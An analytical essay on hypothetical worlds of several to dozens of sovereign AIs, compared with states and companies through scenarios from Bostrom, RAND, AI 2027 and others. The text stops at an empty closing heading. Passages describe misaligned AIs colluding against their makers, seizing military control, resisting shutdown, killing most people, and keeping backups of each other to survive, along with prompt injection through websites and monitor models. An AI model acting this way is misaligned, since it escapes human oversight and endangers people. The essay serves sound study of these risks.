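# Worlds of several to dozens of sovereign AIs, and whether they would grow out of states or companies

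## What are sovereign AIs, and how do they compare with states and companies?

A sovereign AI is an AI system, or a tightly unified group of them, that makes the final decisions about its own resources and use of force and answers to no higher authority. None exists as of December 2026. The idea comes from speculation about what would happen if AI systems far exceeded human abilities. Some writers expect a single system, or a single government in command of such systems, to rule the world. Others expect power to stay divided, and a world of several to a few dozen sovereign AIs is one version of that outcome. It would roughly resemble today's world, in which about two hundred states accept no legal superior.

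States are therefore the obvious comparison. Companies are the other, since they build most of the leading AI systems. Both comparisons are easy to muddle, partly because people who write about AI use "sovereign" to mean at least three different things.

### Three meanings of "sovereign"

The word "sovereignty" has its oldest use in political theory, where its core meaning is "supreme authority within a territory", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty*. Authority includes a right to command, which a robber lacks even if he can force a bank clerk to hand over money. A sovereign claims this right from a source that others acknowledge, nowadays almost always a body of law. Its authority is supreme because no one ranks above it, whereas police chiefs and corporate executives give orders but also have superiors. Everyone living within the territory's borders must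 obey, whatever their family or faith.

Sovereignty also means that foreign powers may not interfere in a sovereign's government. This immunity depends on their recognising it, much as private property depends on neighbours respecting it. Students of international relations call a system with no authority above the states "anarchy", by which they do not mean disorder. Many historians date the system to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, though many others now dispute this, and states came to cover the world's whole land surface only when the European colonial empires broke up in the twentieth century. In medieval Europe, popes, emperors, bishops and nobles all had some claim on the same people's obedience, and very few of them held supreme authority over anyone. Powerful AIs, likewise, would not necessarily divide authority as neatly as states do now.

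In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a sovereign as an advanced AI with an open-ended mandate to act in the world in pursuit of broad and perhaps very long-range objectives. He distinguished it from an oracle, which answers questions, and a genie, which carries out a command and then waits for another. The term doesn't imply high rank. Katja Grace (2014) pointed out in *Superintelligence 15*, a guide for an online reading group, that an AI with an office job would qualify even if it never took over anything. Any human would also qualify if humans were artificial. Bostrom thought the line between genie and sovereign was thin, because a sovereign built to follow the spirit of whatever commands its owner would have given would behave much like a genie.

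Governments and chip sellers use "sovereign AI" in another sense, in which the government is the sovereign and the AI is its equipment. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) collects examples. India announced that it must have its own "sovereign AI". A French government commission warned that the country's lag in AI was undermining its sovereignty and leaving it dependent on others. Nvidia, the American chip designer, defines sovereign AI as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. It also regards its own chips as integral to the effort, which would leave other countries dependent on an American company. "National AI programme" is a clearer name for such efforts.

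An AI can be sovereign in one of these senses without being sovereign in the others. A national AI programme might produce only oracles. An AI with a mandate as open-ended as Bostrom had in mind might work for a ministry and stop when the minister told it to, so it would lack supreme authority. An AI with supreme authority, however, would almost have to be a sovereign in Bostrom's sense too, because a system that waits for commands is under someone else's authority.

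### A four-part test

Four conditions cover most of what an AI would need to be comparable to a state in more than a figurative sense: the power to make final decisions, control of force, resources that sustain it, and recognition by its peers.

Just as a state has supremacy, a sovereign AI makes the final decisions on some range of matters, and nobody can overrule it in law or in practice. The range need not include everything. Many members of the European Union decide their own defence policy but leave trade and currency to common institutions, and other states still treat them as sovereign.

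A sovereign also needs force. This requirement is less obvious, because political theory defines sovereignty by right rather than strength, but a right that nobody enforces will not last long among rivals with no court above them. Some of that force can come from others. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and relies on police, treaties and friendly states. For an AI, force could mean weapons, the ability to break into other powers' computers, or people and machines that would defend its data centres.

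For a sovereign AI, resources take the place of territory. It would need chips, electricity, cooling and repairs, and something to trade for whatever it could not make. Its "borders" might enclose data centres and power stations scattered over several countries. Authority has existed without fixed land, as in the wandering tribe that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts with the modern state, but an AI would have to stay near a power supply.

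Recognition means that other powers make agreements with the AI as an equal and accept that its internal affairs are its own. This condition can be partly met. Taiwan, for example, has an elected government, an army and a large economy, yet only about a dozen states formally recognise it.

| | A state, such as France | A large AI company | An AI model on sale today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions | Yes, except where it shares them with the EU | No; legislatures and courts can overrule it | No; its developer can retrain or withdraw it |
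| Control of force | Yes | Guards and security engineers only | None of its own |
| Resources | Yes, with some dependence on foreign technology | Very large, but held under states' laws | None of its own |
| Recognition by peers | Yes | As a party to negotiate with, not as an equal | None |

People disagree about whether companies can be sovereign. The political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, whom Srivastava and Bullock quote, hold that big technology firms have in effect become "independent, sovereign actors" within the digital realms they created. This is partly true, because a firm whose systems hundreds of millions of people use does set rules for them, and no government supervises most of those rules from day to day. But these firms operate on territory that states control. If a court orders a data centre to close, the state can send police, and the company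 has no force of its own to resist them. This gap between companies and states is wide today but not inevitable, since chartered companies such as the English East India Company once had armies.

Srivastava and Bullock expect states and companies to become entangled rather than one replacing the other. States try to assert control over AI, but they need private companies' chips, data and engineers to govern with it. On this view, a firm can gain a great deal of influence without moving toward independence. Their argument is mainly about firms run by people, though they allow that autonomous AI systems might come to make decisions that conflict with their makers' goals.

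A model on sale today fails every part of the test. Physically, it is a large file of numbers running on computers that someone else owns and pays for. It may work alone for hours on a long task, and within that task it looks a little like one of Bostrom's sovereigns, but the task belongs to someone else. A harder case would be a company that let a model run most of its affairs. The company would hold the money and the legal rights while the model made the decisions, so the result of the test would depend on which of them was treated as the agent.

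### One power or many: Bostrom's vocabulary

Much of the debate about such futures is about whether they end with one power at the top or several. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control effectively the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than humans), and it could allow plenty of variety beneath it. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one, citing the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies.

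A multipolar world is one in which no single power, human or AI, can dominate all the others. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term more narrowly, for a society of competing superintelligent agencies. He gave this outcome less space than the singleton, but *Superintelligence 17*, another of the reading-group guides, cautions against taking his emphasis as the field's consensus and names the economist Robin Hanson as perhaps the most vocal proponent of the multipolar outcome. Under a singleton, almost everything depends on what it values, while with several powers a good deal also depends on how they deal with one another, which economics and game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choices) can help forecast.

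The boundary between a singleton and a world of sovereign AIs is less sharp than the terms suggest. Bostrom counts even a universal moral code as a singleton, provided that its followers can monitor and enforce it well enough to act in concert. By that standard, thirty AIs under a treaty that none of them could break would form a singleton and would no longer be sovereign. So a world of sovereign AIs must have either no such treaty or one weak enough for its members to leave.

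A decisive strategic advantage is a lead, in technology or other resources, large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Such a lead can be hard to recognise. In the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader suggested that the United States may have had one in the first year of the atomic bomb and chose not to use it. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Neither could prove the point, and a power that held such an advantage might be equally unsure of it. If it were cautious, it might not risk acting on it.

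The usual story of how an AI could gain that kind of lead is the intelligence explosion, a thesis that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, credits to the mathematician I. J. Good. A sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still, until the latest version far exceeded human intelligence. Bostrom put the speed of this process in a rough formula:

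rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first the effort comes from human engineers. At some point, which Bostrom called the crossover, most of it comes from the system itself. Suppose the system then applies all its intelligence, *I*, to improving itself while recalcitrance stays at a constant *k*. The formula becomes d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*, so intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, growth is faster than exponential. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, which he did not offer as a forecast, a system that had been doubling in capacity every 18 months takes 7.5 months to double again after the crossover, and grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months.

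A transition from human level to superintelligence that took hours or days would probably leave one project alone at the top, while one that took decades would give several projects time to get there. Bostrom leaned toward the faster end, and *Superintelligence 6*, Grace's guide to that chapter, records her doubts. She asked what the crossover would mean for a firm like Google. If Google made its search engine 10 percent faster, and its staff spent about 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, the firm would save only 0.05 percent of its working time, so the feedback loop would be very weak. The example is more useful as a way to measure the loop than as evidence that the loop is weak, because an AI that writes its developer's code and runs its experiments feeds back far more than a search engine does. Another objection came from the discussion under the guide. Bostrom had imagined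 a human-level AI gaining a sudden boost by reading the whole internet, but the objector expected any such AI to have used up that source on the way to human level, which is roughly what happened with language models.

### States and companies as artificial agents

On one view, powerful artificial agents have long existed. Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by describing the state as an "artificial man" that people make for their own protection. In his comparison, sovereignty is its soul, officials are its joints, reward and punishment are its nerves, and civil war is its death. Hobbes argued that a crowd has no single will, but if each member authorises the same representative, the crowd can make laws, sign treaties and owe debts as one person. Those treaties and debts can outlive everyone who agreed to them. Medieval lawyers had already distinguished the king's mortal body from the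 enduring body of his office, but Hobbes described the whole state as something people had built.

David Runciman, a historian of political thought at Cambridge, connected this idea with AI in *The Handover* (2023). He argues that modern people long ago handed much of the control over their lives to states and corporations, and that handing decisions to AI continues the process. He describes states and corporations as artificial agents that have more power and last longer than any individual.

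In the talk *Emergences*, the computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis (2019) went further. He argued that people who worry about a future superintelligence with its own goals already have examples in corporations. A corporation ends up not exactly serving its founders, shareholders, employees or customers, and none of these groups controls it. Conspiracy-theory groups on Facebook, for example, grew out of its business model without anyone at the company deciding to foster them. Hillis also said that computers help hold such organisations together, because a clerk who could once ignore a senseless or unkind policy often can't when it is built into the software. He saw today's AI systems as becoming the nervous systems of organisations that already have their own aims.

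Hillis based his claim that no individual can control such a body on Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the early study of control systems. As he stated it, a controller needs at least as many possible states as the thing it controls. This seems to rule out control that people already have. A driver steers a car without matching every state of the engine, and a court can dissolve a company that no judge fully understands. Complexity prevents one person from controlling such a body in detail, but it still allows coarse control over the few outcomes that matter most.

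At the talk, the psychologist Alison Gopnik asked Hillis what was new, since Josiah Wedgwood's pottery works had imposed uniform rules on workers in the 1780s. She also saw no reason why an organisation's goals must clash with those of its members, given how much healthier people had become since industrialisation. The physicist Seth Lloyd answered that life expectancy and average height in England fell between 1730 and 1850, as people moved from the countryside into factories. Hillis was fairly hopeful, and compared people in large organisations to cells in a body, which gave up a good deal, including the freedom to reproduce on their own, but on the whole gained from it.

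The main objection to the comparison is that states and companies are made of people, cannot act without them, and are often divided. In November 1989 an East German officer at a Berlin crossing opened the gate without orders, and East Germany ceased to exist within a year. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was reinstated within days. Such episodes make it hard to treat an organisation as a single mind with one set of aims. They also show that an organisation's power is limited, because its orders take effect only if enough people carry them out.

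Hillis's example of the clerk suggests that this check weakens as software takes over carrying out decisions, and a sovereign AI might lack it altogether. Bostrom argued that the parts of an AI system, unlike human employees, need not have preferences that differ from those of the whole, so a rival would have no disgruntled staff to poach or bribe. If he is right, a sovereign AI would fit Hobbes's picture of the artificial man better than any state has. But this unity is still an assumption, because nobody has shown that thousands of copies of one model would stay in agreement for years while doing different jobs with different information.

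## What might a world of several to dozens of sovereign AIs look like?

Most published scenarios of a world with very powerful AI leave governments or companies in charge of the AI. In the few where AIs rule for themselves, there are usually only two or three, or they act as one bloc. Hardly anyone has described a world of dozens of AIs that each rule in their own right. But existing scenarios do describe many of the parts such a world would need, including client states, treaties monitored by inspectors, and companies that pressure a whole continent by withdrawing their services.

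### Whom the machines serve

In *The First Machine Intelligences* (written for Brockman's 2019 collection *Deep Thinking*, published as *Possible Minds*), Hillis called states and corporations "hybrid superintelligences" because they combine people with the computers that coordinate them. He sketched four ways in which purely machine superintelligences might relate to these hybrids.

In one of Hillis's scenarios, each AI belongs to a state, and American and Chinese AIs compete for resources on their states' behalf. A state might not want a competing AI within its jurisdiction, which would keep the number of powers close to the number of states able to build one. In another scenario, companies own the AIs and keep them behind firewalls so that no machine can use another's knowledge. Hillis thought the world was on this course, and that companies able to control their machines' goals would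 become more powerful and autonomous than states. He also imagined AIs that act only in their own interest and, more hopefully, AIs that work for humanity as a whole and strengthen individuals against companies and states.

Only the self-interested AIs would be sovereign, and Hillis thought even they might merge into a single machine, since they have no technical need to keep separate identities. In his picture, AIs that stayed separate would have to deal with states, corporations and organised religions as well as with each other. He supposed that such an AI might see individual people as minor annoyances or useful pawns, but that these institutions could threaten its existence.

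*How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), a study for the American research organisation RAND, describes four scenarios for who could control the development of AI. In one, American companies carry on with little regulation and the government hopes to buy what they invent. In another, the US government and a few allies take over computing, data centres and talent, and other governments start their own programmes for fear of falling behind. In the third, Chinese organisations make a surprise breakthrough. In the fourth, a worldwide consortium of governments, companies and universities tests AI systems and sets standards for them. People control the AI in all four scenarios, but the study adds that AI itself could become "a geopolitical actor" with motives unlike those of governments or companies. It leaves open whether there would be one such actor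 or several.

The kind of institution an AI develops in may matter a good deal. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, a short essay from 2015, argues that AIs running companies would mostly behave well, because they would need to earn money for their electricity and would follow the rules of a capitalist society. AIs heading governments would be much more dangerous, it argues, because governments make their own laws and compete through taxation, subterfuge and war. This contrast depends on somebody else enforcing the law on companies. An AI that started in a company and then stopped answering to any state would also make its own rules, so the argument is a reason to fear sovereign AIs whether they come from companies or governments.

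The best-known image of what one such power might contain comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Freethink's *How AI is being drafted for a digital cold war* quotes him as expecting AI that is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* compares a data centre running millions of copies of such a system to a "country of geniuses". The comparison covers talent and numbers but leaves out everything else that makes a country, such as a government, an army and control of its own food supply, or in this case its electricity. A data centre that a company owns and a utility powers is closer to an extraordinarily productive university. The comparison also leaves unclear how to count powers, because two data centres running the same model could be one country or two, depending on whether they make decisions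 together.

### Scenarios with two or three powers

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025) is the best-known scenario in which AIs make their own deal. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese one, DeepCent, and each country comes to rely on its company's AI for military and diplomatic advice. In the race ending, both countries have built up large stocks of advanced weapons by 2029, and AI advisers help them negotiate what looks like a peace treaty. Both AIs are misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from those their makers intended, and the real bargain is between them. The countries agree to replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which people expect to keep the peace. Instead, it pursues a compromise between its predecessors' goals. The robot economy expands until it needs the land that people live on, and in 2030 Consensus-1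 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

For a while this world has two AIs that nobody effectively overrules, although governments still appear to be in charge. That ends when the two AIs merge under their deal. The scenario's other ending doesn't produce a lasting world of several sovereign AIs either, because people shut down the misaligned American AI in time and build safer ones, and countries eventually join a highly federal world government.

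*AI 2027 Response*, a critique on an online forum, finds the cooperation between the American AI and DeepCent implausible because the two are so unequal and negotiations would involve so much friction. Inequality alone is a weak objection, since strong and weak states often sign treaties with each other and the weak ones get less. The objection is stronger if the more powerful AI expects that it could soon take everything. The critique also notes that *AI 2027* leaves out other large American companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which would probably remain significant players and whose political influence would make it harder for the government to take over the industry.

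*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, has more competitors than the group's *AI 2027*. It gives OpenBrain two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind, because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. As in *AI 2027*, an AI called Consensus-1 enforces a treaty. In a discussion of the scenario, one reader pictured the surviving AIs building their own chip and memory factories, while Consensus-1's robotic police punished anyone who took resources in violation of the treaty. AIs in that position would own a great deal but be subject to Consensus-1's police, so they would resemble companies more than states. Another reader, writing to the AI Futures Project, objected that the people supposedly in charge of Consensus-1 would be in charge only in name.

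Sovereign AIs can also grow out of armed forces. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a scenario from the US Marine Corps University, an American AI pleads for unrestricted access to all defence systems, insisting that only it can stop a Chinese AI from destroying the free world. On 27 May 2030 it takes total control of American national security. Here the rivalry between two states helps produce two AI powers, and each can cite the other as a reason it needs more authority.

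This literature often counts two powers, less because of any argument about AI than because most of it is by Americans writing about competition with China. In August 2026, *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, still framed the matter as competition between the two countries. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. A writer studying how AGI would affect India, the Gulf monarchies or the chip industry might well count more powers.

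### Scenarios with more powers

In a later, wider-ranging RAND study, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) reviewed existing research, interviewed 26 experts and wrote eight scenarios, which they chose for the size of their effects rather than their likelihood. They sorted the scenarios by whether one actor or several lead AGI development, and by who gains: the United States, its adversaries, neither, or nobody because development halts.

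| Scenario | Who holds the AGI | How the powers deal with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Companies and laboratories in the US, Europe, China and Japan | Democracies cooperate and deny their rivals chips |
| Cold War 2 | The US and China, about equally | Each tries to lock other countries into its own AGI |
| The Wild Frontier | Many states, companies and other groups | Disorder, with little effective regulation |
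| The Corked Bottle | The US and China, after an accident slows both | A treaty with monitored data centres, which both evade |
| The New '90s | The US government and its companies | The US decides who gets access |
| Authoritarian Advantage | China leads | China wins influence through surveillance technology, investment and shared computing |
| The AGI Coup | A coalition of AGIs | The coalition determines much of global policy for its own benefit |
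| Mushroom Cloud Computing | The US leads until China takes drastic action | Threats, and possibly war |

AIs rule in their own right only in the scenario *The AGI Coup*, and there they act together. A few companies build AGIs in haste and their safeguards fail. The AGIs coordinate, and people come to depend on them too much to turn them off. Pavel and colleagues explicitly assume, among other things, that AGIs can and will collude on a greater scale than any experiment had shown. If that assumption fails and the others hold, the outcome is close to a world of several sovereign AIs, because the companies still lose control of their AGIs but the AGIs don't combine. Pavel and colleagues have no scenario for this case, but they speculate that people could lose power even if AGIs fail to cooperate, by voluntarily handing over one function after another for efficiency.

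*The Wild Frontier* describes a world with many powers, but they are not sovereign AIs, because human groups still own the systems, however badly they control them. It assumes that AGI is cheap and easy to copy, and compares the result to today's computer attacks, in which many governments and gangs can do harm across the world. One of the draft scenarios shown to interviewees went further, with non-state groups using AGI to create a chaotic, "neo-medieval" order.

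*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios with two endings each. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the same set as a paper. The scenarios run from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion, and differ in how fast AI advances and whether one actor or several control it. In one called *Diplomacy*, governments respond to alarming incidents with joint research and plans for a global monitoring agency. It ends either in a worldwide licensing system from which a few firms profit, or in a pause that mistrust makes unstable.

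Another, *Big AI*, is more useful for thinking about independent powers, because its two endings differ in whether Europe has another supplier. Five American firms dominate in both. In the ending called *Silicon blackmail*, they quietly divide the world market among themselves, and AI systems manage much of their internal business. Two of the firms suspend their services in Europe over its regulations, and the other three hint that they may leave too. The European Union has nothing to replace them with, but it refuses to give in and suffers badly. In *The agent economy*, Europe has built a large computing centre in time, and a European company sells a model nearly as good as the American ones. One firm leaves, four stay, and the EU copes. Having another supplier would presumably also matter to AIs that depended on each other for chips. The five firms are not sovereign even in the harsher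 ending, because part of their dominance comes from an American executive order that holds back freely downloadable rivals.

Even writers who want power to stay divided seldom describe AIs as rulers. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay connected with the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, says that "there aren't many coherent visions" of divided power. It recommends visions of networks of people, specialised AI services and personal AI assistants, all under shared rules. In *Plan B for strong AI*, Bess (2020) sets one part of a chapter in 2114, under a "superintelligent hegemon", and another in 2119, when people and superintelligent machines coexist cooperatively. Neither work describes a society of AI powers with ranks, quarrels and diplomats.

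### An illustration with 24 powers

Suppose that at some point this century there are 24 sovereign AIs. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and every number is invented. The next table divides the powers into three ranks.

| | 4 great powers | 8 middle powers | 12 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI chips | 70% in all | 20% in all | 10% in all |
| Energy | About 30 gigawatts each, mostly from their own power stations | About 4 gigawatts each, partly bought | About 1.5 gigawatts each, mostly bought |
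| Factories | Robots and weapons; two of the four make advanced chips | One or two products that others need | Repairs and ordinary goods |
| Armed force | Missiles, drones, computer attack, some human troops | Air defence and computer attack | Guards, and a patron's promise |
| People under their rule | About 400 million each | About 40 million each | Few or none |

Thirty gigawatts is roughly Great Britain's average electricity use, so a great power would be a large industrial country as well as a very large computer. The 24 powers would together rule about two billion people. The other six billion or so, at today's population, would live in ordinary states, some of which would rent AI from one of the powers. Hillis's essay suggests this mixture of old and new powers, but the proportions are guesswork.

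The idea of patrons and clients comes from RAND's scenarios, in which the United States and China lock other countries into their AGI or win them over by sharing computing power. RAND's clients are states, so including AIs among them is an inference. The middle rank is also an inference, based on how some smaller countries gain influence today. The Netherlands is a modest military power, but a Dutch company, ASML, has long been the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. An AI that controlled such a firm would be worth courting, or perhaps seizing.

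Whether a client counts as sovereign would depend on who owns its computers. If it rents them, its patron can switch it off within hours, so in practice the patron is its superior. If it owns them and only buys replacement chips, an embargo would take years to cripple it, because its old chips would keep working as they wore out and became outdated, giving it time to look for another seller. The 12 clients here own their machines. They would be safest if the two chip-making great powers were rivals, for the same reason that Europe did better with a supplier of its own.

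Part of a sovereign AI's border would be physical, because the computers it ran on would belong to somebody. Hillis saw no reason why a machine superintelligence must stay in any single country or depend on any particular machines, and a copy of one could cross the world quickly. A power's sites could therefore be scattered, and the physical border would run around each of them. Its cables and supply routes would cross other powers' land. States find even one such outpost troublesome. In 2022 Lithuania restricted rail freight to Kaliningrad, a part of Russia separated from the rest, and Moscow threatened to retaliate. A great power with 40 sites might have such a dispute every month.

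The other part of the border would control information, as the firewalls in Hillis's corporate scenario do. A power would worry about what got out, above all copies of itself, and about what came in. In the Centre for Future Generations' *Big AI* scenario, attackers hide instructions in ordinary websites, and AI agents that read the sites misbehave or leak secrets. The firms respond by using smaller models to monitor the main ones, which mostly works. A border guard for an AI would likewise have to inspect almost everything the AI read. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes existing software that works on a stricter principle: in seL4, the core of an operating system, a component can access only the parts of memory it has explicit permission to use. Mathematical proofs support this separation, and autonomous vehicles running seL4 withstood a hacking test by the US defence research agency.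 Nobody has shown that the method would work against persuasive text.

Sovereign AIs might keep embassies even though they could exchange messages in a fraction of a second. States kept theirs after the telegraph, partly because diplomats on the spot can see things for themselves. An AI could send a copy of itself to run on a machine in another power's territory. Unlike a human ambassador, though, the copy would know everything the sender knew, including the worst terms the sender would accept, and the host might open the machine and study the copy to learn it all. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without being able to read it, could in principle protect the copy. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes an encrypted neural network that can train on other people's machines without exposing itself to theft, but says the technique isn't ready for large systems. Until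 it was, a cautious power would send a person or a smaller AI that knew little.

Twenty-four powers make 276 pairs, so they would probably want some general rules as well as agreements between pairs. The obvious treaty would cap the number of chips each power ran. RAND's *Corked Bottle* describes how that might go, with signatories that let monitors into their data centres, cheat anyway, and watch each other for suspicious bursts of scientific discovery or economic growth. AIs might also have a tool that states lack, which is the ability to read each other's code. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* cites work by Andrew Critch and colleagues on programs that can do this, and so can cooperate where they would otherwise be too unsure of each other. But a sovereign AI that opened its code to a rival would also be showing it where to attack.

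An alliance between sovereign AIs would begin, as it does among states, with a promise to defend each other. It could include shared computing, as in RAND's account of China's partnerships. Each ally might also promise to store a full backup of the other, though this is pure inference and has no close human equivalent. An AI that lost every data centre in a war could then start up again abroad with its memory and skills intact. The nearest precedent is a government in exile. Poland's moved to London in 1940 and commanded a considerable army from there, but in July 1945 Britain and the United States switched their recognition to a Stalin-backed government in Warsaw. An AI restored from a backup would depend on its host at least as heavily, even for electricity. The host would also hold the only surviving copy of its ally, and could read it before deciding whether to switch it on.

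## Why a few dozen, rather than one or many thousands?

No established theory predicts a world of exactly 24 sovereign AIs. The initial number of powers would depend on how far ahead the leading AI developer was, how much it cost to compete, how easily rivals could copy each other, and how large a single AI-run organisation could grow. Current evidence on these points supports several powers fairly well, but the case for dozens is weaker and relies largely on counting powers that are far behind the leaders.

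### How a few months' lead could become a large one

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for a couple of years. She argues that the same gap could matter far more once AI greatly speeds up AI research. The leader would make more progress each month, so a rival three months behind would be further behind in ability than it would be today.

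The gap in ability is how much the leader improved during the months of its lead. If ability doubles every *T* months, a lead of *L* months amounts to a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*). A three-month lead is half a doubling, or a factor of 1.4, when ability doubles every six months. When ability doubles every two weeks, the same lead is six and a half doublings, or a factor of about 90.

| Lead | Ability doubles every 6 months | Every 2 months | Every 2 weeks |
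|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | About 90 |
| 7 months | 2.2 | 11 | About 37,000 |

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. At the slow rate in the table, several American and Chinese developers would remain serious rivals, but at the fast rate even the second-placed company might be helpless against the leader. Cotra thinks that all other AI systems might then be unable to defend anyone against the leader's AI, and that people might have to rely on that same AI for protection from it.

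These factors are less precise than they look, because ability has no agreed unit. An AI that is 90 times better at research doesn't immediately have 90 times as many drones, since factories take time to build. The gap would also shrink if progress hit a limit, because the followers would reach it a few months later. So a leader would have to use its advantage while it lasted. Governments could try to keep several companies level, but Cotra notes that this would be hard to engineer and a tighter race leaves less time for safety work. Powers that started level might become unequal later, as in the researcher Tom Davidson's growth model, but that affects how long such a world lasts rather than how it begins.

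### The cost of entry

Very few organisations can afford to compete. By January 2026 the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). They needed over 10 gigawatts of electricity, roughly twice what New York City uses. The five biggest cloud companies spent $443 billion on infrastructure in 2025 and planned to spend $645 billion in 2026, according to Visuals for Humans' *Who Owns the Future?*. Governments spend much less. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the US government's non-defence spending on AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion the year before.

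Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If staying at the frontier takes a share that large, the world has room for only about seven to ten such developers. The required share could fall if somebody found a way to train models with much less computing power. It could also rise, since Epoch AI thinks the top developers may capture a much larger share within a few years.

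Two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Google owns more than any other company. Google also has a leading laboratory, so it is closer than OpenAI or Anthropic to having the resources that a sovereign AI would need.

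Chips are also useless without electricity, water for cooling, data and skilled workers. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models how a country's AI grows when it needs all of these and each takes a different amount of time to obtain. A country with plenty of chips can stall because it lacks the power or water to run them. An adversary can therefore attack whichever input is easiest to disrupt, and the paper cites Iran's use of drones against data centres.

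The supply chain is harder still to build, and no country has all of it. In *Programmable Sovereignty*, García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) argue that only the United States and China can pursue control of every layer of AI production. They call the result the "N-2 problem" because, in a world of *N* states, all but two depend on one or both of the leaders. They give examples of both leaders using this dependence. In 2025 China extended its export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, to foreign-made products containing even traces of Chinese material. On 13 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce gave Anthropic ninety minutes to restrict two of its most capable models to US citizens. Anthropic instead withdrew both models worldwide.

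The N-2 claim is more convincing about the dependent states than about the two leaders. García-Herrero and Dutta say that Taiwan dominates chip manufacturing and that China dominates critical minerals, so the United States can't yet build everything itself. Strictly speaking, no state has a complete supply chain, though China may be getting closer. Gul (2026) reports in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

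García-Herrero and Dutta recommend that the other states pool computing power and specialise in the parts they do well. Their modest aim is a coalition with some shared machines that could keep critical services running if a supplier cut it off, and could negotiate to regain access. If such a coalition held together, it might add one power to the world, or two if Europe and Asia formed separate ones, but not dozens.

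### Copying, theft and downloadable weights

The cost of entry matters less than it would if every newcomer had to train its own model, because a finished model is a file that is easy to copy. On 4 November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the numbers that make up the model. At one byte each, its 2.8 trillion weights would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Anyone who stole the weights of a frontier model would likewise get the model without paying for the enormous effort of training it.

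From January 2026, models with downloadable weights lagged the best closed models by only four months on average, according to Epoch AI's figures from that May. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match a closed American model. Amazon's downloadable model Ergo took 177 days to match Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Developers can also copy a model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers, but American companies have an obvious reason to stop this. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the reasons why Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

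Copying a frontier model increases the number of models much faster than the number of powers. Anyone who downloads one still needs data centres to run it on a large scale, and an army or a protector to keep control of them, so most downloaders would only be users. The exceptions would be states and companies that already had the data centres but couldn't train a good enough model, and there may be a dozen or two of those.

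Published weights would also help little in a fast intelligence explosion. If ability doubled every two weeks, the newest model would be about 400 times as able as a four-month-old one. A company that expected its model to decide a war would also be unlikely to publish it. Theft would do more to equalise the powers because a thief could take the newest model, but the thief would then need enough chips to keep improving it. If several states stole the same model and it later escaped their control, the copies might share goals and act as a single power.

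### How large could one power grow?

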